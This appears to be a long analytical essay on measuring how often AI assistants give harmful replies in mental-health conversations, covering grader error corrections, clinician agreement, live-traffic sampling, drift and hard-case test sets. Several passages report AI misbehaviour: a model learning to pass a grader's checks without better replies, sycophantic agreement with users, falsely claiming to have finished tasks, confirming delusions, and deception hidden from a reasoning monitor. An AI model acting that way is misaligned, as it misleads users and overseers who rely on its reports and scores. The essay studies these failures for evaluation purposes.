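Suppose a grader marks 13.5% of 100,000 replies as failing. In a random sample of 1,000 of those replies, people mark 10.0% as failing and the grader marks 13.6%. The estimated failure rate is 10.0 + *λ*(13.5 − 13.6), which is 9.9% when *λ* = 1. A newer version of the method chooses the *λ* that minimizes the estimate's variance. If the grader is useless, *λ* goes to zero, and the estimate is the failure rate people found in the sample.

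The benefit of using a grader depends on how common failures are. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures this benefit by effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval without the grader. The table shows the effective sample size when 1,000 random human labels are combined with a very large number of replies marked by a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

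| True failure rate | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen correction | Prediction-powered inference, best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,260 | 2,260 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 150 | 1,150 |

If a company has 1,000 labels and the failure rate is 1%, using the labels for a Rogan-Gladen correction gives a much worse estimate than ignoring the grader and counting the failures that people found. For the correction to be worthwhile, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both when the failure rate is 10%, and about 99% when it is 1%. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites simulations from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) in which prediction-powered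 inference outperformed Rogan-Gladen most when the grader was weak.

Prediction-powered inference, however, needs human labels from the same kind of replies as those being measured. Suppose the labels come from a hard-case test set in which half the replies fail. The grader marks 47.5% of that set as failing, so with *λ* = 1 the method adds 2.5 points to the grader's figure for live traffic. This raises the figure from 13.5% to 16%, further from the true 10%. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer here, provided the grader is as accurate on live traffic as on the test set. Lee and colleagues point out that this is its main advantage. But equal accuracy is a big assumption, because failures in a hard-case test set may be easier or harder to recognise than failures in ordinary conversations.

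### What steady errors do to a reduction

Suppose an update lowers the true failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, a reduction of 65%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both models. It marks 13.5% of the old model's replies as failing and 8.0% of the new model's, a reduction of only 41%. Nearly 5 points of each figure are false alarms, and an improvement in the assistant can't remove them. In general,

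*measured reduction = true reduction × θJ / (θJ + 1 − Sp)*

where *θ* is the old model's true failure rate. The table applies this to a true reduction of 65%, with 90% sensitivity throughout.

| True failure rate before the update | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 58% |
| 1% | 9% | 31% |

Missed failures alone don't change the measured percentage reduction if the grader misses the same share in both models. For example, if the true failure rates were 10% and 3.5%, a grader that missed a tenth of failures in both models and raised no false alarms would give rates of 9% and 3.15%, which is still a 65% reduction. If OpenAI's grader made the same errors on the August and October models, the true reduction was therefore at least as large as the reported one.

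### A grader that misses more of the new model's failures

Now suppose the true failure rate falls from 10% to 6%, a reduction of 40%, while the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% on the old model to 60% on the new one. With no false alarms, the measured rate falls from 9% to 3.6%, a reduction of 60%. If the true rate had stayed at 10%, the measured reduction would still have been 33%. With a specificity of 95% on both models, the measured reduction for the fall to 6% would be 39%, close to the true 40% only because the false alarms happen to offset the drop in sensitivity.

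Fiedler found that a grader can be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. The study used exam questions with known answers, so the graders' mistakes could be counted. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right more often than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. The grader, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw grades put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. A Rogan-Gladen correction that assumed equal accuracy on both models increased the error, putting Qwen ahead by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

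Even a modest difference in the grader's accuracy between models can make a comparison misleading. On mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the difference in *J* was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends that published comparisons include the grader's sensitivity, specificity and *J* separately for each model, with intervals. OpenAI's announcement gives none of these for its grader.

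Training could lower the grader's sensitivity if the model learns from the same standard that later scores it. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. Suppose the old model fails in 10 of every 100 risky conversations, and the grader catches 9 of those failures. Training reduces the 9 to 3.6, because the standard describes them, but leaves the one that the grader misses. The grader's sensitivity then falls from 90% to 78%, even though the grader hasn't changed. The measured failure rate falls by 60%, from 9% to 3.6%, while the true rate falls by 54%, from 10% to 4.6%.

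The gap widens if the model learns to pass the grader's checks without giving better replies. A grader that checks for sympathy and a crisis hotline might pass a reply that offers both and then agrees that the neighbours are spying on the user. If undetected failures rise from 1 to 2.4 per 100 conversations, the true failure rate is 6% and the sensitivity is 60%. The measured reduction is still 60%, but the true reduction is 40%, as in the example at the start of this subsection.

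How often this happens is unknown. No published study appears to have measured a mental-health grader's sensitivity before and after a model was trained to meet the grader's standard. OpenAI didn't say whether it used the grader itself to train the model, which would be riskier than if the training and the grader had only shared a written guide. OpenAI's clinicians found smaller reductions in failures than its automated tests did. This could be because the grader misses some kinds of failure, but the two used different baselines, so the difference is weak evidence.

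The clinicians may not have been fully independent of the training either. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI in one or more ways, including writing ideal replies and rating the models' replies. The announcement doesn't say whether any of them did both.

Checking for a large drop in the grader's sensitivity would not take much work. Detecting a fall from 90% to 60% takes about 30 truly failing replies from each model. If the old model fails 10% of the time and the new one 6%, people would have to grade about 300 random replies from the old model and 500 from the new one to find that many, without knowing which model wrote each reply or what the grader had decided. Auditors could do the same. This check treats the human grades as correct, but clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is.

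### Agreement beyond chance

Some of the 71 to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds the chance level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Two clinicians who each reject half the replies would agree 50% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. If each rejects a fifth, they would both reject 4% of the replies and both accept 64% by chance, which makes the chance agreement 68%. The same observed agreement of 75% then gives a kappa of only (0.75 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.22.

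| Observed agreement | Kappa if each clinician rejects half | Kappa if each rejects a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Because the clinicians' rejection rate is unknown, OpenAI's percentages could reflect anything from moderate agreement to almost none beyond chance. The conversations were difficult, so a high rejection rate is plausible, which makes the middle column more likely. OpenAI called the reliability "fair", which means 0.40 to 0.59 on one common scale for agreement statistics. That range would fit, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which scale it used.

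The level of agreement also limits how accurate each clinician can be. If every reply is either good or bad, and each clinician is equally likely to misjudge either kind, independently of the others, then two clinicians who agree 75% of the time are each right about 85% of the time. If half of GPT-4o's replies were bad, random errors at that rate would make the measured reduction about 0.7 times the true one, and the reported 39% reduction on psychosis and mania would correspond to a true reduction of about 55%. This could explain part of the gap between the clinicians' figures and the automated ones.

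### Studies of clinicians

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found very poor agreement among three psychiatrists who rated AI replies to mental-health prompts. The researchers wrote prompts of varying severity and directness, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session on the rating scales, the psychiatrists independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

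The researchers measured the reliability of the psychiatrists' ratings with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies and not from the raters. For a single psychiatrist, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56.

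Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous topics. Ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points on replies about ADHD. The difference in deviation between the suicide and ADHD replies was statistically significant (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26 points).

One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", and explained in an interview that a high grade required the assistant to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another accepted a reply if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the more lenient one gave a 4.

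Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got much better agreement with a more specific rating form. They were validating VERA-MH, an automated test in which one language model plays a person who may be suicidal and another grades the chatbot's side of the conversation. Six clinicians graded 90 conversations, three to each conversation, using 30 items such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it gave a suitable crisis resource. The items determine a rating, from best practice to high potential for harm, on each of five dimensions.

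The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82. Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. The clinicians still disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons, most often with one choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from their rating forms. The VERA-MH form classes a failure to mention being an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, so its raters did not have to decide the question that divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists. The VERA-MH clinicians also all worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and received feedback on their consistency between batches. Their agreement shows that trained colleagues can apply this form consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might not accept its rules.

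Measured agreement also depends on the replies being rated. Like kappa, the intraclass correlation is low when the replies are all of similar quality, even if the raters are fairly accurate. Jafari and colleagues used ordinary replies from four models, which may have varied little in quality. Nearly a quarter of the VERA-MH ratings, by contrast, were for high potential for harm, so the clinicians had more clear differences to agree on.

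### Studies of model graders

Bentley and colleagues also compared four language models with the clinicians' majority ratings. The models' agreement with those ratings (alpha) was between 0.77 and 0.82, about the same as among the clinicians. Despite this agreement, the models missed 15 to 23% of the failures that the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm.

The study's counts for GPT-4o as the grader imply a specificity of about 94% on ratings that the clinicians considered best practice or merely suboptimal. With 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity, a true 65% reduction in failures, from 10% to 3.5%, would look like a 36% reduction. The graders were very consistent when they regraded the same conversations, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, but a consistent grader can still repeat its mistakes.

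GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians also varied with the chatbot it was grading. Alpha was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Each group had only 30 conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations, so some of the difference may be because its replies were easier to grade. Either way, a company cannot assume that a grader it validated on an old model will be equally accurate on a new one.

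Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, found model graders less reliable on safety than on other qualities. Three experts and four model graders scored replies to 1,000 counselling conversations on seven qualities. Each conversation had one human reply and nine from language models. The researchers averaged the scores for each responding model and checked whether the graders ranked the models as the experts did. The intraclass correlation between graders and experts was 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance (practical next steps), but 0.26 to 0.69 for safety.

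The safety estimates are imprecise because they rest on the averages of only nine models, all of which the experts scored between 4.5 and 5 out of 5. The lowest correlation, for OpenAI's o4-mini, had a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.70. The graders were also lenient, scoring safety 0.12 to 0.25 points higher than the experts did. That is a large difference given that the experts' average was about 4.7, only 0.3 below a perfect score. The average from o4-mini was 0.03 below perfect, so it detected about an eighth of the shortfall that the experts found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four graders at ranking models on safety, detected a little over half.

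Developers often validate a grader by showing that it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with one another. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported this result for GPT-4.1 as the grader on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations. Sword Health (2025), a digital health company, reported a similar result for its test of mental-health chatbots. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues reported that their grader matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the reviewed cases were split almost evenly between the two labels. If the grader and the experts had each given one label only 10% of the time, 83.3% agreement would have meant a kappa of 0.07.

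A grader that matches the experts' level of agreement may still be unreliable if the experts often disagree, and an overall figure for a broad test can hide poor grading of rare, dangerous replies. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) makes a similar point about model scores, since a good overall result on HealthBench doesn't show how a model handles psychiatry. It picks out 610 mental-health conversations with clinicians' help and compares 20 models on them, using three graders from different companies. This guards against a grader favouring its own company's models, but not against errors that all three graders share.

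OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented an open test that more than 80 licensed mental-health experts helped to develop. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as the emergencies that most earlier tests focused on. The number of experts who helped write a test is little evidence of how consistently they would grade the replies. Experts may also find it harder to agree on ordinary conversations, which have fewer clear rules than conversations with someone in immediate danger.

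### Noise or a difference of clinical judgment

If disagreement is noise, more graders will reduce it. Three clinicians who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, reach a correct majority about 94% of the time. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the overall intraclass correlation was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. It would reach 0.75 with about nine psychiatrists, though reaching that level for boundaries and disclaimers would take more than thirty.

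Jafari and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in clinical judgment. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another wanted replies that would encourage people to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. The most lenient psychiatrist gave a higher score than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%, whereas random errors would have split about evenly. On this view, an average score is a compromise none of the psychiatrists would endorse, and further discussion would only lead some of them to give up a reasonable position.

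There is good evidence that the psychiatrists' grades differ consistently, but it doesn't show that every difference is a matter of principle. Some people simply give lower marks, and the psychiatrists were interviewed after the rating, when they may have described their reasoning as more systematic than it was. Three raters are also too few to separate schools of thought from individual habits. Having each psychiatrist grade the same replies again a few weeks later would help distinguish random error from settled differences in judgment, because only random error would make them disagree with their own earlier grades.

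The distinction affects how a company should report a reduction. Suppose an update's only effect is that the assistant says in every reply that it is an AI and not a professional. A clinician who requires that statement would see a large fall in failures, and one who doesn't would see none. Averaging their results would give a moderate improvement that neither observed. Statistical corrections don't help, because they move the grader's figure towards the judgment of whichever clinicians supplied the labels.

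Publishing the reduction separately for each clinician, or for each written standard, would be more informative. Clinicians can disagree about how many replies are bad and still agree that the new model gives fewer of them. If nearly all the clinicians found a substantial fall, the improvement would not depend on whose judgment one accepts. OpenAI published a single pooled percentage for each area, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

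## Rates measured in live traffic

Even with a perfect grader and millions of conversations, a rate from production traffic describes only the conversations a company could examine, in the weeks it examined them. If different people start using the assistant, or the same people start using it differently, the rate can change while the model stays the same.

### From conversations to a rate

Calculating a rate from raw conversations takes roughly five steps. The examples here come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

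1. The company decides which conversations are eligible. These make up the sampling frame, and nothing outside it can affect the result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer website, all from 12 to 19 December 2025.
2. It removes identifying data. OpenAI automatically strips out account identifiers and personal details. At Anthropic, a language model reads the conversations, and researchers see only counts and summaries for groups above a minimum size. This protects users, but it makes labelling mistakes hard to catch, and a problem that affects only a handful of people may drop out of the results.
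3. A detector picks out the conversations worth grading. Sharma and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of the problems they were studying. Their final rates may therefore be about a tenth too low. Williams and colleagues skipped this step and graded their whole sample.
4. A grader labels the replies. The wording of its instructions matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model told to name a problem in every conversation will always find one, and recommends giving it a "nothing notable" option.
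5. The company decides how much each result counts. In a random sample of replies, people who write more have more influence on the rate. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) kept only one conversation per user, which cut a sample of 1 million conversations to about 639,000.

### Conversations outside the sampling frame

Williams and colleagues left out several kinds of ChatGPT traffic. They note that their rates best represent the traffic that remained, but they don't estimate how the excluded traffic differs. The table gives plausible guesses about how each exclusion shifts the measured rate of bad replies on mental health from the rate in all traffic.

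| Excluded traffic | Likely effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Too low, if people opt out because they discuss painful or private things |
| Temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history | Too low, for the same reason |
| Enterprise accounts | Too high, because conversations at work are less often about a personal crisis |
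| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Too high for mental health, but possibly too low for false claims of having finished a task |
| The API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models | Unclear, because these products range from office software to companion apps |
| Conversations with attached files | Unclear, because people upload spreadsheets but also screenshots of a fight with a partner |
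| OpenAI's own employees | Probably small |

These effects could be large. Suppose private users (those who opt out or use temporary chats) account for 20% of traffic and receive bad replies three times as often as everyone else. If the company measures 5 bad replies per 100,000 in the traffic it can see, the rate in all traffic is 7 per 100,000.

These gaps affect a relative reduction less, provided that the excluded conversations improve as much as the others and their share of traffic stays the same. But that share can change. If news stories about leaked chat logs led a quarter of the people who discuss suicide to switch to temporary chats, the measured rate of bad replies on suicide would fall by about 25% even if the assistant hadn't improved.

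OpenAI's October 2025 announcement doesn't say which conversations were eligible, so outsiders can't tell whether its production figures have the same gaps. Different age limits also complicate comparisons between companies. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18 and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors, while ChatGPT also has teenage users.

### Drift under a single model

Williams and colleagues sampled each model's traffic in a different period. The GPT-5 sample covers 7 August to 11 November 2025, GPT-5.1 covers 12 November to 9 December, GPT-5.2 covers 11 December to 31 January, and GPT-5.4 covers 12 to 26 March 2026. The GPT-5.2 period includes Christmas and New Year and the GPT-5.4 period does not, so the season may explain some of the rise in bad replies on emotional reliance between those two models.

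Rates also change without a new model. The median variation in weekly rates within one deployment (the period when a given model was in use) was greater than the median change from one deployment to the next, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were greater. The researchers excluded weeks with unusually small samples and excluded GPT-5.4 because its sample covered too short a period.

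A modest change after a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it, while a very large change is harder to attribute to ordinary drift. For example, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, a factor of 3.3. OpenAI's 65% reduction is a factor of 2.9, which would put it among the larger changes in this study. Drift could have caused some of that reduction, but probably not all of it.

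Some of the weekly variation may come from chance and from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) rather than from users and seasons.

### Other changes around a release

A new model can also attract different users. Sharma and colleagues found that about 40% of Claude conversations were about software development. Under 1% of those showed moderate or severe signs of the problems they were studying, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If a new model is good at programming and more programmers sign up, the overall rate will fall even if the replies are no better.

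Routing can also change a model's measured failure rate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT uses a router that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI trains the router continuously. Suppose the fast model receives 1,000 risky conversations, of which 200 are hard. It fails in 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. If the company then sends all the hard ones to a reasoning model, the fast model's failure rate halves to 5%, although the model hasn't changed. If the reasoning model fails in 20% of the hard conversations, the failure rate for the whole product is 8%, only 20% lower than before.

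Companies also change system prompts without changing a model's name. After one version of GPT-4o proved sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily), OpenAI withdrew it and edited the system prompt of the version that stayed in use.

Product safeguards can also affect the measured rate, because a company can count either what the model wrote or what the user saw. The rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) are predictions for the model's output alone. OpenAI expected the rates in production to be lower, because other safeguards would stop some bad replies. If a company compared a model-only rate from before an update with a rate for the whole product afterwards, the rate would fall even if the model were no better.

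Sharma and colleagues tried to track Claude's rates over time and ran into many of these problems. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe signs of trouble increased, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, so the new models were an obvious possible cause.

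But the increase was spread over several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Risky topics had become more common, but the rate also increased within those topics. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the number of complaints, the troubling share rises from 2% to 2.7%, even though the number of troubling conversations is the same. Sharma and colleagues concluded that they couldn't attribute the increase to a single cause, which seems right.

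### Random assignment

A randomised rollout would isolate the model's effect. The company would assign users at random to the new or old model during the same weeks, and keep the system prompt, routing rules and safeguards the same for both groups. News, holidays and new users would then affect both groups equally, apart from chance differences, which a confidence interval takes into account.

The company should assign each person, rather than each message, to a model, because a model's reply affects what the user writes next. Even then, comparing failure rates in risky conversations can be misleading. If the new model is warmer, more people may tell it about suicidal thoughts, and their conversations may be easier or harder to handle than the ones the old model gets. To avoid this problem, the company can count bad replies per assigned user, which also captures any harm from drawing out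 more risky conversations. Or it can grade only the reply to the first message each person sends after assignment, which the new model can't yet have influenced.

A company like OpenAI would have little trouble finding enough users for this measurement. In an earlier example, measuring a 65% reduction from a failure rate of 10% meant screening 1.7 million messages per model. At 20 messages per user, that is 85,000 people in each group, or about 0.01% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Allowing for several messages from the same person would raise the number, but it would still be feasible. Some people would have to keep the worse model for a few weeks, though that happens in any gradual release.

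OpenAI has reported at least one result that comes close to this design. In early A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users at the same time, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. A/B tests normally assign users at random, but the system card doesn't describe how OpenAI assigned them. It also omits sample sizes, confidence intervals and absolute rates, and describes the measurement as preliminary. On a fixed test set, the sycophancy score fell by a similar 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052.

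Random assignment doesn't correct for a grader that misses more of the new model's failures. This could have happened with GPT-5, because OpenAI trained it with a reward based on a sycophancy score. If the same scoring method also graded the A/B test, the true reduction could be smaller than the measured 69 to 75%.

A weaker alternative is to compare the days just before a release with the days just after. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves its users, and Anthropic chose such a period for the study. A short period leaves little time for seasonal change, but people who try a new model in its first days may differ from those who wait.

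### Published rates

Both companies have published other figures based on real conversations. The first three rows of the table come from the GPT-5 system card.

| What the study measured | Conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, o3 compared with GPT-5 Thinking | Representative of ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% and 2.1% of replies flagged |
| Factual errors, o3 compared with GPT-5 Thinking | Prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic | 12.7% and 4.5% of claims wrong |
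| Factual errors, GPT-4o compared with GPT-5's fast model | Prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic | 12.9% and 9.6% of claims wrong |
| Claude's sycophancy when giving personal guidance | About 38,000, from March and April 2026 | 9% of conversations |
| Claude's severe "reality distortion potential" | 1.5 million, from December 2025 | 0.076% of conversations |

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, such as a claim to have finished a task that it hadn't. A monitor checked for this in the reasoning that the models write before they answer. It flagged a 56% smaller share of replies from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking than from o3, the older model. About one in fifty of the newer model's replies was still flagged. OpenAI reported both models' rates for deception, which it did not do for sycophancy.

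The monitor had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84% on an internal set of conversations, but its precision could be quite different in ordinary traffic, where deception may be rarer. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies from each model, the true rates would be about 4.6% and 1.3%, a reduction of 71%. The true reduction would be smaller if GPT-5 Thinking revealed deception in its written reasoning less often than the other model did.

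The size of the drop in factual errors depends on the unit of measurement. For the fast model, the share of claims that were wrong fell by 26%, but the share of replies with at least one major error fell by 44%, from 20.6% to 11.6%. Part of the difference may be that the fast model makes fewer claims per reply, and so has fewer chances to make a major error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the chart behind these figures, shows an average of 5.9 correct claims per reply for the fast model, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o.

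Anthropic's study of personal guidance is unusually helpful because it reports both how often users asked for guidance and how often Claude failed when they did. About 6% of conversations asked for guidance on users' personal lives, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, or about 0.5% of all conversations. The rate of sycophancy was 38% in guidance conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones, which is why Anthropic concentrated on them in training.

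Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, twice the rate in conversations without pushback. If users pushed back more often, the overall failure rate would probably rise even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor in relationship guidance, but it measured this in a stress test, not in live traffic.

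Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment, which they define as an assistant leading people to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't fit their own values. They found severe reality distortion potential, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user made-up information, in 0.076% of conversations. That is about 1,140 conversations, enough for a narrow 95% interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%.

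The grader creates much more uncertainty than the sample size does. Its rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of cases, on a four-level scale from none to severe. A grader that rated every moderate case as severe would also meet that standard, so this is weak evidence that the grader counts severe cases accurately. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

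This rate of 76 per 100,000 is about fifteen times the 5.2 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4's bad replies on mental health, but the two studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted whole conversations, some with dozens of replies, while Williams and colleagues counted single replies. Sharma and colleagues also counted made-up information as severe reality distortion even when the user had no delusions. The gap therefore doesn't show that Claude is worse. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary a lot between companies because their models behave differently and attract different people. Neither company's figures are a good guide to an app like Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters.

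Anthropic also runs a classifier on Claude's website that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with sources of help. Anthropic's post about these safeguards reports Claude's test scores, but not how often the banner appears or how often Claude's replies fail in live conversations about suicide.

### Illness and outcomes

Traffic contains users' messages and the assistant's replies, but no diagnoses. Someone who writes about being followed may have psychosis, be working on a novel, or have a real stalker. Anthropic's banner also appears for fiction about suicide, so even an exact count of banners would not give the number of people at risk. Someone who is seriously ill may also show no sign of it, for example if they only ask the assistant for recipes. OpenAI's 0.07% therefore estimates the share of users whose messages look like psychosis or mania, which may differ from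 the share who have either condition.

The effects of a conversation on the user's life are even harder to observe. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then returned to say it didn't sound like them. These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a decision don't return to the same conversation to report it.

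User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. An earlier Anthropic study found that people usually sounded more positive as emotional conversations went on, but people may also sound happier after the assistant confirms their delusions. Anthropic suggests interviewing people afterwards to learn what happened as a result of the guidance they received.

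Comparing OpenAI's figures with the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people, because the two cover different periods. In the survey, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1 and 2% say they made a plan. OpenAI's figure for explicit signs of planning or intent is 0.15% of users in a single week. With a stable set of users, the yearly figure would be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% if different people did so each week. The survey's figure for planning lies between these extremes.

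The two sources also count different things. The survey counts American adults' answers to direct questions, while OpenAI's detector counts people of many ages and countries, and only if they bring up suicide with ChatGPT. Asking a random sample of ChatGPT users the survey's questions would allow a fairer comparison. With the users' consent, researchers could then check the answers against their conversations to find out how many people with suicidal thoughts never mention them to ChatGPT.

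## Test sets built from hard cases

Live traffic can't show how a model behaves until after its release, and even then a random sample contains few failures. At GPT-5's rate of 5.6 bad self-harm replies per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations would probably contain none. The same model failed on 5.1% of a set of difficult self-harm conversations that OpenAI assembled, so 1,000 conversations like these would yield about 51 failures. For the same amount of grading, the hard cases produce roughly 900 times as many failures for comparing models.

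### Production Benchmarks and Challenging Prompts

OpenAI calls its main hard-case test sets Production Benchmarks. It introduced them in 2025 because its recent models scored almost perfectly on an older set of requests for forbidden content, so that set could no longer show small changes. Each set covers one category, such as self-harm or hate. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI tests the model without the product's other safeguards.

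The names of these test sets can be misleading. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described the conversations as "representative of production data", which suggests ordinary traffic. In later cards, it described them as representative of challenging examples and put the results under the heading "Challenging Prompts". Williams and colleagues define challenging prompts as real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. The GPT-5.4 card also has a section called "Production Benchmarks with Representative Prompts", but it covers ordinary conversations.

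OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the company's warning that error rates on hard cases don't represent those in production traffic, and adds that its tests for users under 18 don't estimate how often bad replies occur in typical use.

Dividing a test score by a constant may not give an accurate production rate, because the right divisor can change from model to model. For self-harm, the failure rate on the test set was about 1,300 times the production rate for GPT-5.1 and 350 times for GPT-5.4. OpenAI does use a constant for a test of gender bias, whose prompts often drew biased answers from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It considers these prompts ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides the result by 10.

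### Prompts that failed by chance

A language model can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time on each of 1,000 prompts, and each prompt was added to the test set because the model failed on it once. All 1,000 original replies were failures, but if the company runs the same model again, only about 300 replies will fail. That looks like a 70% reduction, although the model has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

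In practice, some prompts cause failures far more reliably than others. If *p* is a prompt's chance of causing a failure, and the averages cover all the prompts that the company screened, an unchanged model will show

*apparent reduction = 1 − (average of p²) / (average of p)*

Suppose the company screens 1,000 prompts that fail 90% of the time and 9,000 that fail 10% of the time. It finds 900 failures in each group. On a second run with no change to the assistant, 810 of the first 900 prompts fail again but only 90 of the other 900 do, so failures appear to have halved. If the company keeps only the prompts that fail twice, the apparent reduction on the next run shrinks to 18%, but the set leaves out most of the prompts that fail only occasionally.

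*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult expert questions, shows the same effect. Its creators filtered out questions that leading models could answer, but models still scored above zero on the rest. The creators attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Evaluators can correct for regression to the mean by running the old model again and comparing the new model with that second score. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it ran the August version of GPT-5 on its new mental-health and emotional-reliance sets. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the rise in the mental-health score from 0.273 to 0.926.

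### Prompts taken from one model's failures

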